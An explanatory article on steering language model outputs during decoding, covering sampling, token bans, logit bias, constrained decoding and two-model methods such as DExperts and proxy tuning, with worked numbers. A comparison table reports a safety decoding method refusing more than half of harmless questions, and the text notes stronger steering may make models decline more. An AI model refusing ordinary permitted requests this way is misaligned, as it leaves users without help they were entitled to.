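# Steering language model outputs during decoding

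## How a language model picks words, and where steering can act

Decoding-time steering is a family of methods for changing what a language model writes without changing the model. A language model produces text in small pieces, and at each step it assigns a probability to every piece that could come next. A separate procedure, decoding, uses those probabilities to choose the next piece. Steering alters that procedure, usually to make the text less toxic, safer, more helpful or more varied. The idea is older than ChatGPT. *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), lists a 2021 system that cleaned up toxic text this way. The model being steered is called the base model. Its weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed, and it may or may not already have been trained to behave well.

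### From logits to a word

The pieces are tokens: short words, fragments of longer ones, punctuation marks. For each token in its vocabulary the model computes a raw number, the logit, from the prompt and the text so far. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is the next-token distribution.

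For example, a model with a vocabulary of only four words might be continuing the reply "You are such a". If the logits are 1.39 for *friend*, 1.10 for *fool*, 0.69 for *star* and 0 for *clown*, their exponentials are about 4, 3, 2 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 10, gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here *friend*. It is simple, but Wang and colleagues note that deterministic rules like this one often produce repetitive, predictable text. A decoder can instead draw a token at random according to the probabilities, often after reshaping them. Temperature reshapes them by dividing every logit by a number T before the softmax. At T = 0.5 the four probabilities become 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03, and at T = 2 they flatten to 0.33, 0.28, 0.23 and 0.16.

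Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, sets the probabilities of the rest to zero and rescales. With k = 2, *friend* gets 0.57 and *fool* 0.43. No single k suits every step, because a fixed k discards good tokens when many continuations are about equally good and keeps bad ones when only one or two make sense. Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, instead keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.8, that set is *friend*, *fool* and *star*. *A Systematic Characterization of Sampling Algorithms for Open-ended Language Generation* (2020) credits top-k to Fan and colleagues in 2018 and top-p to Holtzman and colleagues in 2020.

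A mask is a rule that sets the probabilities of some tokens to zero and rescales the rest. Top-k and top-p are both masks, and they choose which tokens to keep based only on probability, not on how the reply would continue after each one.

### Why one token can settle the rest

Each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next step. The probability of a whole reply y to a prompt x is therefore a product,

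P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

and every factor after the first depends on y₁. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, give the example of a story that opens with Billy waking up in a hotel, or in a spaceship. One word separates two very different stories. A person who said the wrong word by accident would be unlikely to change the story to fit it, they add, while a language model might do just that.

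They measured how often such forks occur in GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. For each question they took one answer and, at each token position, swapped in every alternative token the model had given at least a 5% probability. They had the model finish the answer 30 times from there, then used a statistical test to find positions where the mix of final answers shifted abruptly. The share of answers with at least one shift was 0% on a coin-flip puzzle, 7% on short stories, 43% on MMLU (a set of exam questions) and 63% on a puzzle about joining the last letters of names. These percentages are rough because each task had only 30 examples. In one trivia question, the correct answer was the most likely outcome until the 34th token, where the model named the wrong actress. Continuations from that point overwhelmingly ended with her.

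That token was not an early one, and on three of the tasks most shifts fell in the middle of the answer. Opening tokens do matter more than most, because they set the direction and tone of a reply, and earlier studies found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens. But when Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared different places to steer in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, position was only a partly useful guide, and steps where the model spreads its probability over many tokens were a better one.

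### What an unfinished reply is worth

Steering requires some idea of where each token leads. The running example therefore has a second set of invented numbers, which give the chance that the finished reply is harmless, given each next token.

| Next token | Probability | Chance the finished reply is harmless | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| friend | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| fool | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
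| star | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| clown | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.66 |

The chance for *fool* is above 0 because the sentence may still turn out affectionate, and the chance for *friend* is below 1 because the rest of the reply may still be unsafe. The chances in the third column are called values. The value of an unfinished text is the expected final reward if the base model continues from it without steering. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) sets the reward at 1 for a safe reply and 0 for an unsafe one, so the value is the probability that the reply ends up safe. Averaging the four values, weighted by the four probabilities, gives 0.66, the value of "You are such a" before the model picks the next word.

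Ordinary sampling settings also change this number, but only as a side effect. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 for this one step raises it to 0.70, because the most probable word is a kind one. Top-k sampling with k = 2 lowers it to 0.63, because it removes *star* but keeps *fool*. If *fool* had been the most probable word and *friend* the second most probable, the lower temperature would have made the reply more dangerous.

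The usual measure of how far a new distribution q has moved from the model's own distribution p is the KL divergence:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σᵢ q(i) ln( q(i) / p(i) )

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. In the example, it is 0.06 nats for a temperature of 0.5 and 0.36 nats for k = 2. Always choosing *friend* would raise the expected value to 0.95, but the divergence would be 0.92 nats and every reply would contain the same word. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) treat a large KL divergence as a sign that the model may be losing its other abilities. It is only a proxy, but most work on steering reports some version of this trade-off between reward and drift from the original model.

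### Reward models and training

Developers of real systems usually have a reward model, which scores finished answers, instead of true values. They train it on pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they prefer, so that the gap between two scores predicts how likely people are to prefer one answer to the other. Unfinished text differs from the finished answers the reward model was trained on, so some steering methods train a prefix scorer, a model that estimates the value of unfinished text.

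The standard use of a reward model is to change the base model itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights towards higher scores. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, write the goal as

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

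where r is the reward, π the model in training, π_ref the model before this stage, and β the price of drifting away from it. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a common algorithm for the job, and it limits how far any single update can move the model. DPO (direct preference optimisation) needs no separate reward model. It adjusts the weights straight from the preference pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

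Training builds the behaviour into the weights, so the model needs no extra computation to run. According to Mudgal and colleagues, however, the reward is hard to change afterwards. Einbinder and colleagues add that fine-tuning is expensive, can reduce general abilities or damage earlier alignment, and has to be repeated whenever the goal or the base model changes.

### Prompts, hidden states and filters

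Prompting, like steering during decoding, is an alternative to retraining. It changes only the input, by adding instructions or examples. It doesn't require access to the model's internals, but small changes in wording can produce large differences in the output.

Another approach edits hidden states, the intermediate numbers that the network computes on its way to the logits, typically by adding a fixed vector to them during generation. Pan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models*, warn that this can harm the model's performance on other tasks. They count it as a form of steering during decoding, whereas Wang and colleagues put it in a separate category. Wang and colleagues' narrower usage is cleaner because it separates methods whose effects are easy to measure from those whose effects are harder to trace. If a method acts on the output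 probabilities, we can see how much it changed them at each token. An edit to hidden states affects the probabilities only through the remaining layers of the network, which makes its effects harder to follow.

Filters act after the model has finished its answer. A separate classifier checks the answer and withholds it if the risk looks too high. Filters work with any model, but as Einbinder and colleagues point out, blocking an answer does not determine what the user should get instead.

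Pan and colleagues ran a small comparison of these types on the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2. They counted how many adversarial attacks each method resisted and how many harmless questions it refused.

| Method | Where it acts | Attacks resisted | Harmless questions refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 38% | 5% |
| URIAL | prompt | 67% | 16% |
| SCANS | hidden states | 98% | 1% |
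| SafeDecoding | decoding, with a trained expert model | 95% | 54% |
| RA-LLM | check outside the model | 98% | 36% |

Testing one method of each type on one model from 2023 is not enough to rank the types. The categories are also loose. Pan and colleagues classify SafeDecoding as fine-tuning because it requires training an expert model, while Wang and colleagues classify it as guided decoding because the expert then guides the choice of tokens. In the last column, the method that steers token choice resisted nearly all the attacks, but it also made the model refuse more than half of the harmless questions.

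### Four places to act

Suppose the reply so far is "You are such a" and we want a harmless ending. The bluntest option is to remove tokens with a mask that sets the probability of *fool*, and perhaps *clown*, to zero, however likely they were.

A softer option is to reweight the tokens. This is usually done with a tilt, which shifts probability from tokens with lower scores to tokens with higher scores. A number λ, the guidance strength, sets how far the scores can move the distribution, and λ = 0 leaves it unchanged. The scores can come from a prefix scorer or from the difference between two other models' predictions.

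Another model can also make the choice. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, describe one such method, called nudging, by Fei and colleagues. A large base model without alignment training writes most of the text, but when the probability of its top token falls below a threshold, a small model with alignment training supplies the next words. In the example the top probability is 0.4, so the small model takes over only if the threshold is higher than that.

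Finally, one can sample several continuations from the base model and keep the highest-scoring one. Best-of-n does this with complete answers, and Mudgal and colleagues also do it with short blocks of tokens, choosing one block before the model writes the next. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes algorithms that pick single tokens from "meta-generation" algorithms, which work on partial or full sequences and so can also backtrack. These options are easy to combine. Hu and colleagues, for instance, reweight tokens at selected steps and then apply best-of-n to the results.

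### What steering offers and what it needs

Steering's appeal is mostly practical, because one copy of the base model can serve different applications, groups of users and safety rules. These also change, and Chittepu and colleagues argue that repeating the training for each of them is expensive.

The strength of steering can also be adjusted during decoding. In training, β is fixed before the run starts, so trying another value means another run. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) describes DeRa, a decoding method that imitates DPO-trained models at different values of β without retraining for each one. Goals can be changed during decoding too. Mudgal and colleagues combined prefix scorers for several rewards while the model was running, and also used a scorer with a base model it had not been trained with.

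"No retraining" applies only to the base model. Someone still has to train the reward model, and often a prefix scorer too. Mudgal and colleagues built their scorer from the same small model they were steering, and Hu and colleagues trained one as large as the base model. The scorer has to run alongside the base model, which makes every reply slower or more expensive.

Access is the harder limit, because removing or reweighting tokens requires the logits, or at least the probabilities. Methods that combine two models usually also need both to share a vocabulary, which Pan and colleagues say tends to confine them to models from the same series. Anyone who runs an open-weight model has this access, as does a company working on its own model, but paying users of closed models have less and less of it. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) state that requests that set the temperature, top-p or top-k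 can fail with an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, a model from October 2026. According to *Create chat completion*, in OpenAI's developer reference, support for such parameters differs between models, particularly newer reasoning models. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users quote an error message indicating that reasoning models do not return token probabilities, though one user still got some from GPT-5.1.

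Repeated sampling needs none of this, only a way to score the results. But choosing between partial continuations requires a service that can continue a reply from a given beginning. Anthropic lists that feature, too, among those that can return an error on Haiku 5.5. Without it, an outside user can still sample complete answers and choose among them.

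## Blocking and penalising chosen tokens

The simplest way to steer a model is to pick some tokens in advance and block them or make them less likely. This needs no reward model and almost no extra computation.

### Bans, penalties and learned weights

A ban is a mask that blocks a fixed list of tokens. Banning *fool* after "You are such a" sets its probability to zero, and dividing the other three probabilities by the remaining 0.7 gives 0.571 for *friend*, 0.286 for *star* and 0.143 for *clown*. The ban therefore raises the probability of *clown*, an insult that wasn't on the list, from 0.1 to 0.143. Bans can also block the tokens of certain languages, an example given in *(G)I-DLE* (2025).

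A penalty subtracts a fixed number from a token's logit, which makes the token less likely but leaves it available. Subtracting 2 from the logit of *fool* divides its odds by e², or about 7.4, which lowers its probability from 0.3 to 0.055. A bonus adds to the logit instead, so adding 2 to the logit of *friend* raises its probability from 0.4 to 0.83. Both are tilts with λ = 2, in which the chosen token scores −1 for a penalty or +1 for a bonus and all other tokens score 0. As a penalty grows without limit, the token's probability approaches 0, so the penalty becomes a ban.

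Someone still has to write the list. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, learned a weight for every token instead, a method called vocabulary shifting:

z′ᵢ = zᵢ + λwᵢ

Here wᵢ measures how typical token i is of non-toxic text. To get the weights, the researchers collected about 150,000 of the least toxic documents in a web corpus and about as many of the most toxic. They froze GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and trained two numbers per token to improve its predictions on both kinds of document. They added one number to the token's logit in toxic documents and the other in non-toxic documents. During generation, they always added the non-toxic number, with λ = 3.

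Suppose the learned weights were 0.2 for *friend*, −0.6 for *fool*, 0.1 for *star* and −0.2 for *clown*. Using the invented values from the running example, the three methods compare as follows.

| | Unsteered | Ban on *fool* | Penalty of 2 on *fool* | Learned weights, λ = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| friend | 0.400 | 0.571 | 0.540 | 0.661 |
| fool | 0.300 | 0 | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| star | 0.200 | 0.286 | 0.270 | 0.245 |
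| clown | 0.100 | 0.143 | 0.135 | 0.050 |
| Chance of a harmless reply | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.26 |

The learned weights do better because they also lower *clown*, but I chose numbers that agree with the values, and real weights may not. The weights are also the same in every context, so they would lower *fool* just as much in a reply about *King Lear*.

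### How well this worked in 2020

Gehman and colleagues tested both a word filter and vocabulary shifting on a benchmark that later detoxification work often reuses. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages linked on Reddit, 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, then cut each sentence in half and used the first half as the prompt. They scored toxicity with Perspective API, a commercial classifier that estimates the probability that a text is toxic. About 22,000 prompts scored 0.5 or more and counted as toxic.

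For each prompt, the model generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest toxicity score among the 25, averaged over prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 scored 0.5 or more. Both metrics depend only on the most toxic continuation for each prompt, so they can be high even when most continuations are fine. If every continuation had a 2.6% chance of being toxic, the toxicity probability would be 0.48, which is what GPT-2 got on non-toxic prompts.

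| Method | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Same, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Same, non-toxic prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, unsteered | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Word filter | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Vocabulary shifting | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Retraining on non-toxic text | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.23 |

The word filter, which used a public list of profanity and slurs, barely reduced toxicity. Vocabulary shifting did slightly better on most measures, but raised perplexity on ordinary web text from 18.0 to 19.0. Retraining GPT-2 on the non-toxic documents reduced toxicity far more, with a perplexity of 18.6. A fourth method, PPLM, which edits hidden states, reached a toxicity probability of 0.17 on non-toxic prompts. However, this was measured on only 10 continuations per prompt instead of 25, and the worst of a smaller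 sample tends to be milder. PPLM also took 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2.

Toxicity classifiers of this kind rely heavily on swearwords, as Gehman and colleagues point out. This should exaggerate the benefit of a filter that removes swearwords, so the small effect measured is stronger evidence of the filter's weakness. The classifier also overrates the toxicity of text in African American English, and its labels matched the researchers' own judgements on 80 of 100 GPT-2 outputs. The model had only 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and no alignment training, so the exact figures don't carry over to current models. I still expect a word list to miss insults that a modern model builds from ordinary words.

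### Words that don't fit into tokens

People list words to ban, but a mask acts on tokens. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "catatonic", which a model might write as "cat" and "atonic". Banning "cat" blocks every word that starts with that token. Gehman and colleagues' filter blocked only the token that would complete a listed word. That leaves the other words available, but the model has already written "cat" and has to finish the word some other way.

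Banning a word's inflected forms makes the list of banned tokens longer. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, had models play Taboo in Italian, where a player describes a target word without using the forbidden words on a card. One of their methods banned any token that began with a forbidden stem or was itself the beginning of one. On a card that forbade the phrase "per la miseria", it masked 2,171 tokens, because many other words start with "per" or "la". Across 194 cards, it masked an average of 469 tokens per card, out of a vocabulary of about 262,000.

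A strict ban can also produce misspellings. In *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024) asked a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to write without a given vowel and masked every token that would have broken the rule. Without the letter *i*, its instructions for tying a tie included "unches" and "necktube". Elsewhere the model used Cyrillic letters that look like the banned Latin ones. The mask allows all of these outputs, and an insult could get past a ban in the same way.

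### Backing up and rewriting

Newer samplers wait until the whole banned phrase has appeared. Paech and colleagues' sampler checks the text after each token. When it finds a listed phrase, it returns to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and draws again. The new probability, before rescaling, is

p_new = p_old × 10^(−10s)

where s, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the ban. At s = 1 the ban is effectively total. At lower settings a phrase can survive if the model has no good alternative.

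In their example, a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving when "tapestry" is on the list. The model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the runner-up, "Mural", 0.0005. With s = 0.2, the probability of "Tapestry" falls to 0.0099. The sampler also discards any token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability, which still excludes "Mural". "Tapestry" therefore stays, and the sampler stops checking for it at that position to avoid an endless loop.

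Paech and colleagues built the sampler to remove clichés and tested it on Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight Google model, with lists of up to 8,000 overused phrases. The sampler removed all of them, and GPT-5, the judge model, gave the writing a slightly higher score than the 68 out of 100 it gave the unsteered model's. Banning the phrases' tokens instead lowered the score to 28 and produced text with severe repetition and broken grammar. At s = 0.4, the sampler still removed about 90% of the phrases in ordinary writing but allowed them when the prompt explicitly asked for them.

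Blocking 1,000 phrases cut throughput by 69%, and blocking 8,000 cut it by 96%, though Paech and colleagues call lists this long overkill for most uses. They leave toxic text to future work, and I wouldn't assume the result carries over to it. A cliché has many harmless substitutes, but a model blocked from producing one insult may simply produce another.

### What a mask leaves out

Even a perfect list has a subtler problem. Suppose we want the answers the model would give if we sampled complete answers over and over and threw away those that break a rule. This keeps the relative probabilities of all acceptable answers. To get the same result one token at a time, the decoder has to use

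q(i) ∝ p(i) · c(i)

where c(i) is the chance that the model, continuing without steering after token i, ends up with an answer that follows the rule. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, call c the expected future grammaticality, because their rules are grammars, such as the syntax of a programming language. It is the value from the running example, with a reward of 1 for following the rule and 0 for breaking it.

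A mask replaces c(i) with 1 whenever success is still possible, however unlikely. If the finished reply must be harmless, the mask changes nothing in the example, because all four words can still lead to a harmless reply. The correct probabilities are 0.58 for *friend*, 0.27 for *star*, 0.09 for *fool* and 0.06 for *clown*.

The standard illustration uses strings of five binary digits. The rule allows 00000 and any string that starts with 1, which makes 17 strings. If the model gives every string the same probability, each allowed string should have a probability of 1/17. But Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *The Parser Already Knows* that with a mask, 00000 comes out half the time, because the mask allows both 0 and 1 as the first digit and a string that starts with 0 then has only one way to continue.

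Park and colleagues tried this rule on Mixtral, an open-weight model, with a prompt that asked for a binary string ending in 1. Without the mask, the model produced one about 90% of the time. With the mask, its output always had the required format but ended in 1 only 30% of the time.

The size of the distortion depends on how often the model would break the rule. If a banned word is rare, c is close to 1 for nearly every token and the distortion is small. If the model would break the rule almost constantly, as when it must avoid a vowel, the distortion builds up over the text. Discarding answers that break the rule is also impractical in that case. Melcer and colleagues note that if each token has a chance p of breaking the rule, it takes about 1/(1 − p)^d attempts to get a clean answer of d tokens. For 200 tokens, that is about 7 attempts at p = 0.01 and 1.4 billion at p = 0.1.

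### Correcting the distortion

Park and colleagues' correction, ASAp, starts as an ordinary mask and learns from its own samples. After each sample, it calculates how much probability went to forbidden continuations and lowers its estimates of c along that sample's path. A single draw of 00000 is enough to show that starting with 0 almost never leads to an allowed output. ASAp provably converges to the right distribution with enough samples, but on some tasks it had barely improved after 2,000. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) considers it impractical for this reason.

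A more faithful distribution does not always give better answers. On one programming task, 1,588 of ASAp's 2,000 samples were correct, compared with 12 with the mask. On another, 69 of ASAp's samples were correct, compared with 363 with the mask. In the second case, ASAp was converging slowly, and the mask happened to favour the most likely outcome.

Melcer and colleagues developed AprAD as a compromise between masking and ASAp. When the model generates a forbidden token, masking goes back one step and ASAp goes back to the start. AprAD goes back a random distance, usually to a recent point where several next tokens were likely. They compared the three methods on the banned-vowel task, with 25 prompts per method and four AI researchers as raters.

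| Method | Quality (1–5) | Respects the intent of the ban (1–3) | Model calls per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsteered | 4.68 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Mask | 3.56 | 2.32 | 1 |
| AprAD | 4.52 | 2.84 | 4.2 |
| ASAp | 1.72 | 2.36 | 321 |

ASAp scored low on quality mostly because it was limited to 2,000 model calls, which often left it with only a word or two of output. That test was small, but AprAD also helped in a practical one, which aimed to stop a 15-billion-parameter coding model from calling functions that don't exist. On the tasks where the methods' outputs differed, 21% of programs were correct without steering, 22% with a mask and 26% with AprAD, which used only 8% more model calls.

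Another approach is to predict c. Özgü and colleagues drew 1,000 unsteered outputs for each grammar, recorded whether each was valid, and trained a small model to predict validity from the current position in the grammar and the next token. The decoder adds the logarithm of the prediction to each allowed token's logit. On average, the KL divergence from the correct distribution was four to five times lower than with masking, and decoding took at most 1.25 times as long. The trained model is in effect a small prefix scorer whose reward is valid syntax. Predicting harmlessness is harder, because no parser tracks how close a reply is to becoming an insult.

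*Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) uses a warning sign that takes less compute, the total probability of the tokens that the rule still allows. If no word may be longer than five letters, this total drops sharply after "30-yr fixed mortg", because finishing "mortgage" would break the rule. The method writes several texts in parallel, discards those with low totals and copies the better ones. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model with the mask applied, which gives up the advantage of leaving the weights unchanged.

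### Controls in current software

The most basic control is logit bias, a number the user assigns to a token and the software adds to the token's logit. Paech and colleagues banned tokens with a bias of −100, which multiplies a token's odds by about 10⁻⁴³. ExLlama, a program for running open-weight models, can ban whole strings. Özgü and colleagues list XGrammar and Outlines as tools for making output follow a grammar. The serving program SGLang includes both, and vLLM, another serving program, includes XGrammar.

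Phrase backtracking needs more access to the model. One version of Paech and colleagues' sampler works through any interface that uses OpenAI's older text-completion format and returns the probabilities of the top tokens. The restrictions on Claude Haiku 5.5 and OpenAI's reasoning models suggest that users of closed models can't rely on having this access.

When blocking isn't available, the fallback is to list the forbidden words in the prompt, which can work surprisingly well. In the Taboo study, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b followed the rules on 97% of cards with the words listed in the prompt and a chance to reason first. With reasoning, banning tokens in advance gave 92%, and backing up after a forbidden word gave 87%. Almost all the failures under blocking were descriptions that contained the target word, which was not on the list. Without reasoning, the prompt did worse than blocking,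 at 72% compared with 82% for both kinds of blocking.

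## Steering by the difference between two models

A pair of language models can score each word according to its context, which a fixed word list cannot do. One model generates the kind of text we want and the other generates the kind we want to avoid, so the difference between their predictions indicates which tokens to favour. For example, *fool* loses probability after "You are such a" because the second model gives it a higher probability than the first does. It loses little in a reply about *King Lear*, where both models give it a high probability.

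### The shared formula

Let z be the base model's logits, z⁺ those of the desired model and z⁻ those of the undesired one. The steered logits are

z′ᵢ = zᵢ + λ(z⁺ᵢ − z⁻ᵢ)

A logit is the logarithm of a token's probability plus a constant that is the same for every token, and these constants cancel in the softmax. In terms of probabilities, the rule is therefore

q(i) ∝ p(i) · ( p⁺(i) / p⁻(i) )^λ

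This is a tilt in which each token's score is the log-ratio ln(p⁺/p⁻). With invented predictions for the two extra models, the running example looks like this:

| | Base | Desired | Undesired | Ratio (largest set to 1) | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| friend | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| fool | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1/4 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| star | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
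| clown | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1/2 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Chance of a harmless reply | 0.66 | | | | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0 | | | | 0.13 | 0.31 |

Only the relative sizes of the ratios matter. *Clown* becomes less likely, even though both extra models give it the same probability, because *friend* and *star* have higher ratios. At λ = 1, the reply is as likely to be harmless as with the penalty of 2 on *fool*, but the KL divergence is 0.13 nats instead of 0.19.

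### GeDi and DExperts

Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, used one small model in both roles. They fine-tuned a GPT-2 with 345 million parameters on labelled text, such as positive and negative film reviews, so that a label at the start determines which kind it writes. Running the model once with each label gives two probabilities for the text so far plus a candidate token, P⁺ and P⁻. If both classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the chance that this text belongs to the desired class:

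P(desired) = P⁺ / (P⁺ + P⁻)

GeDi multiplies the base model's probability for the token by this chance, raised to a power above 1. In the example, if the earlier text favours neither class, the chances are 2/3 for *friend* and *star*, 1/2 for *clown* and 1/3 for *fool*. The real method also corrects for the length of the text. Because this chance can't exceed 1, no token gains the enormous advantage that an unlimited ratio could give it.

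An ordinary classifier would have to run once for every candidate token, or over 20,000 times per step for a typical vocabulary, while GeDi needs only two runs. Steering the largest GPT-2 with GeDi took 0.095 seconds per token, compared with 0.060 without steering and 3.1 with PPLM, the method that edits hidden states. Comparing the two classes also removes much of what they share. When Krause and colleagues generated text with the small model alone, it tended to turn every prompt into a film review. Words typical of reviews are likely under both labels, so they mostly cancel out.

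In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) applied the shared formula directly. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on about 160,000 comments that at least half the annotators had marked as toxic, and another on 1.4 million comments that no annotator had marked as toxic. They used the two copies to steer GPT-2 Large, with λ = 2, on 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Toxicity probability is again measured over 25 continuations per prompt.

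| Method | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Distinct three-word sequences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, unsteered | 0.52 | 25.5 | 0.85 |
| Non-toxic model alone | 0.46 | 40.6 | 0.86 |
| Retraining on non-toxic web text | 0.36 | 31.2 | 0.84 |
| GeDi | 0.22 | 60.0 | 0.83 |
| DExperts, subtracting only the toxic model | 0.19 | 52.0 | 0.73 |
| DExperts, two small models | 0.12 | 38.2 | 0.83 |
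| DExperts, two large models | 0.13 | 32.4 | 0.84 |

The non-toxic model barely helps on its own, so most of the effect comes from the contrast between the two models. When the base model replaces the non-toxic model, toxicity still falls sharply, but the text becomes less fluent and less varied. Subtraction alone hardly works for sentiment. On prompts that GPT-2 always continued negatively, subtracting a negative model made 4% of continuations positive, compared with 36% when a positive model was also added.

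DExperts matched GeDi with a toxic model fine-tuned for three minutes on only about 650 comments. Human raters saw a smaller benefit than the classifier did, judging DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only 10% more often than the reverse. Part of the gap arises because the raters compared single continuations, while the table's figures are based on the worst of 25.

### Imitating a tuned model

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, used the same arithmetic to imitate training. Their desired model was the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, and they subtracted the untuned model of the same size. They added the difference to the logits of the untuned 13-billion or 70-billion model, with λ = 1. The results at 70 billion were:

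| Test | Untuned | Proxy-tuned | Directly tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Win rate on open-ended instructions | 3.7% | 88.0% | 90.4% |
| Arithmetic word problems solved | 9.6% | 32.0% | 51.8% |
| Toxic continuations of hateful text | 67.4% | 0% | 0% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3% | 59.2% | 68.3% |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative answers | 53.9% | 85.1% | 79.6% |

On average, proxy tuning closed 88% of the gap between the untuned and directly tuned models. It closed about half the gap in arithmetic and outscored the directly tuned model on TruthfulQA's open questions, which invite common misconceptions. The untuned model starts with very low scores because it often fails to address the question, so part of the improvement comes from the small models steering it to answer.

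The formula can also be written as z⁺ + (z − z⁻), which is the small tuned model plus whatever the larger size adds. The extra size helped in arithmetic, where the small chat model alone solved only 23% of problems, but mostly didn't in programming, where the small code model alone usually did at least as well as the combination.

The difference (z − z⁻) resembles contrastive decoding. In *Contrastive Decoding*, Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) compared a large model's predictions with those of a much smaller one, for example 13 billion parameters against 125 million. They aimed to improve writing in general, and their method produced higher-quality text than the large model alone, with no extra training.

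Liu, Han and colleagues also varied the steering strength λ from 0.2 to 2. Truthfulness kept rising with λ, but the share of informative answers peaked at 0.4, perhaps because stronger steering made the model decline to answer more questions.

### Why the difference acts as a reward

Proxy tuning subtracts a model's earlier version from its tuned version. If the tuning followed the RLHF objective, which maximises reward minus β times the KL divergence, this difference has an exact meaning. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, start from the objective's known solution:

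π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

An ideally trained model π* thus gives each answer its old probability times a factor that grows with the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) / β = ln( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + C(x)

C depends only on the prompt, so it doesn't affect which answer ranks higher. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which makes the log-ratio a sum over tokens. Each token therefore has its own share of the reward, even though people only compared finished answers.

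*Alignment-Aware Decoding* derives that share precisely. A token's log-ratio multiplied by β equals any reward earned at that step plus the change in value that the token causes. This value is a soft version of the one defined earlier, with extra weight on the best continuations. In the running example, with a reward of 1 for a harmless reply and β = 0.4, the ratios for *friend*, *fool*, *star* and *clown* would be 1, 0.28, 0.95 and 0.47, close to the invented ratios in the first table.

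Liu, Guo and colleagues use the result to change β after training, a method they call DeRa. The base model and the subtracted model are the same untuned model, so the formula simplifies to

z′ = λ · z_aligned + (1 − λ) · z_untuned

Setting λ = 0 gives the untuned model, and λ = 1 gives the aligned one. Values in between mix the two, which later work uses to make text more varied. Setting λ = 2 imitates a model trained with half the β. But at λ = 10, one refusal began to lose coherence, with words running together.

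DeRa's formula is exact for whole answers, but applying it one token at a time is an approximation. An exact version would also weight each token by the tilt's effect on everything that could follow it. DeRa omits this factor, much as a mask does not account for the chance that the output will finish within the rules. At λ = 1 the omitted factor is the same for every token, so there is no error.

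The reward interpretation also depends on how the models were made. In proxy tuning, the ratio reflects how a 7-billion-parameter model would continue the text, and the 70-billion-parameter model might continue it differently. DExperts did not train its models on preferences, so its log-ratio measures how typical a token is of non-toxic comments compared with toxic ones.

### A reward model that needs no subtraction

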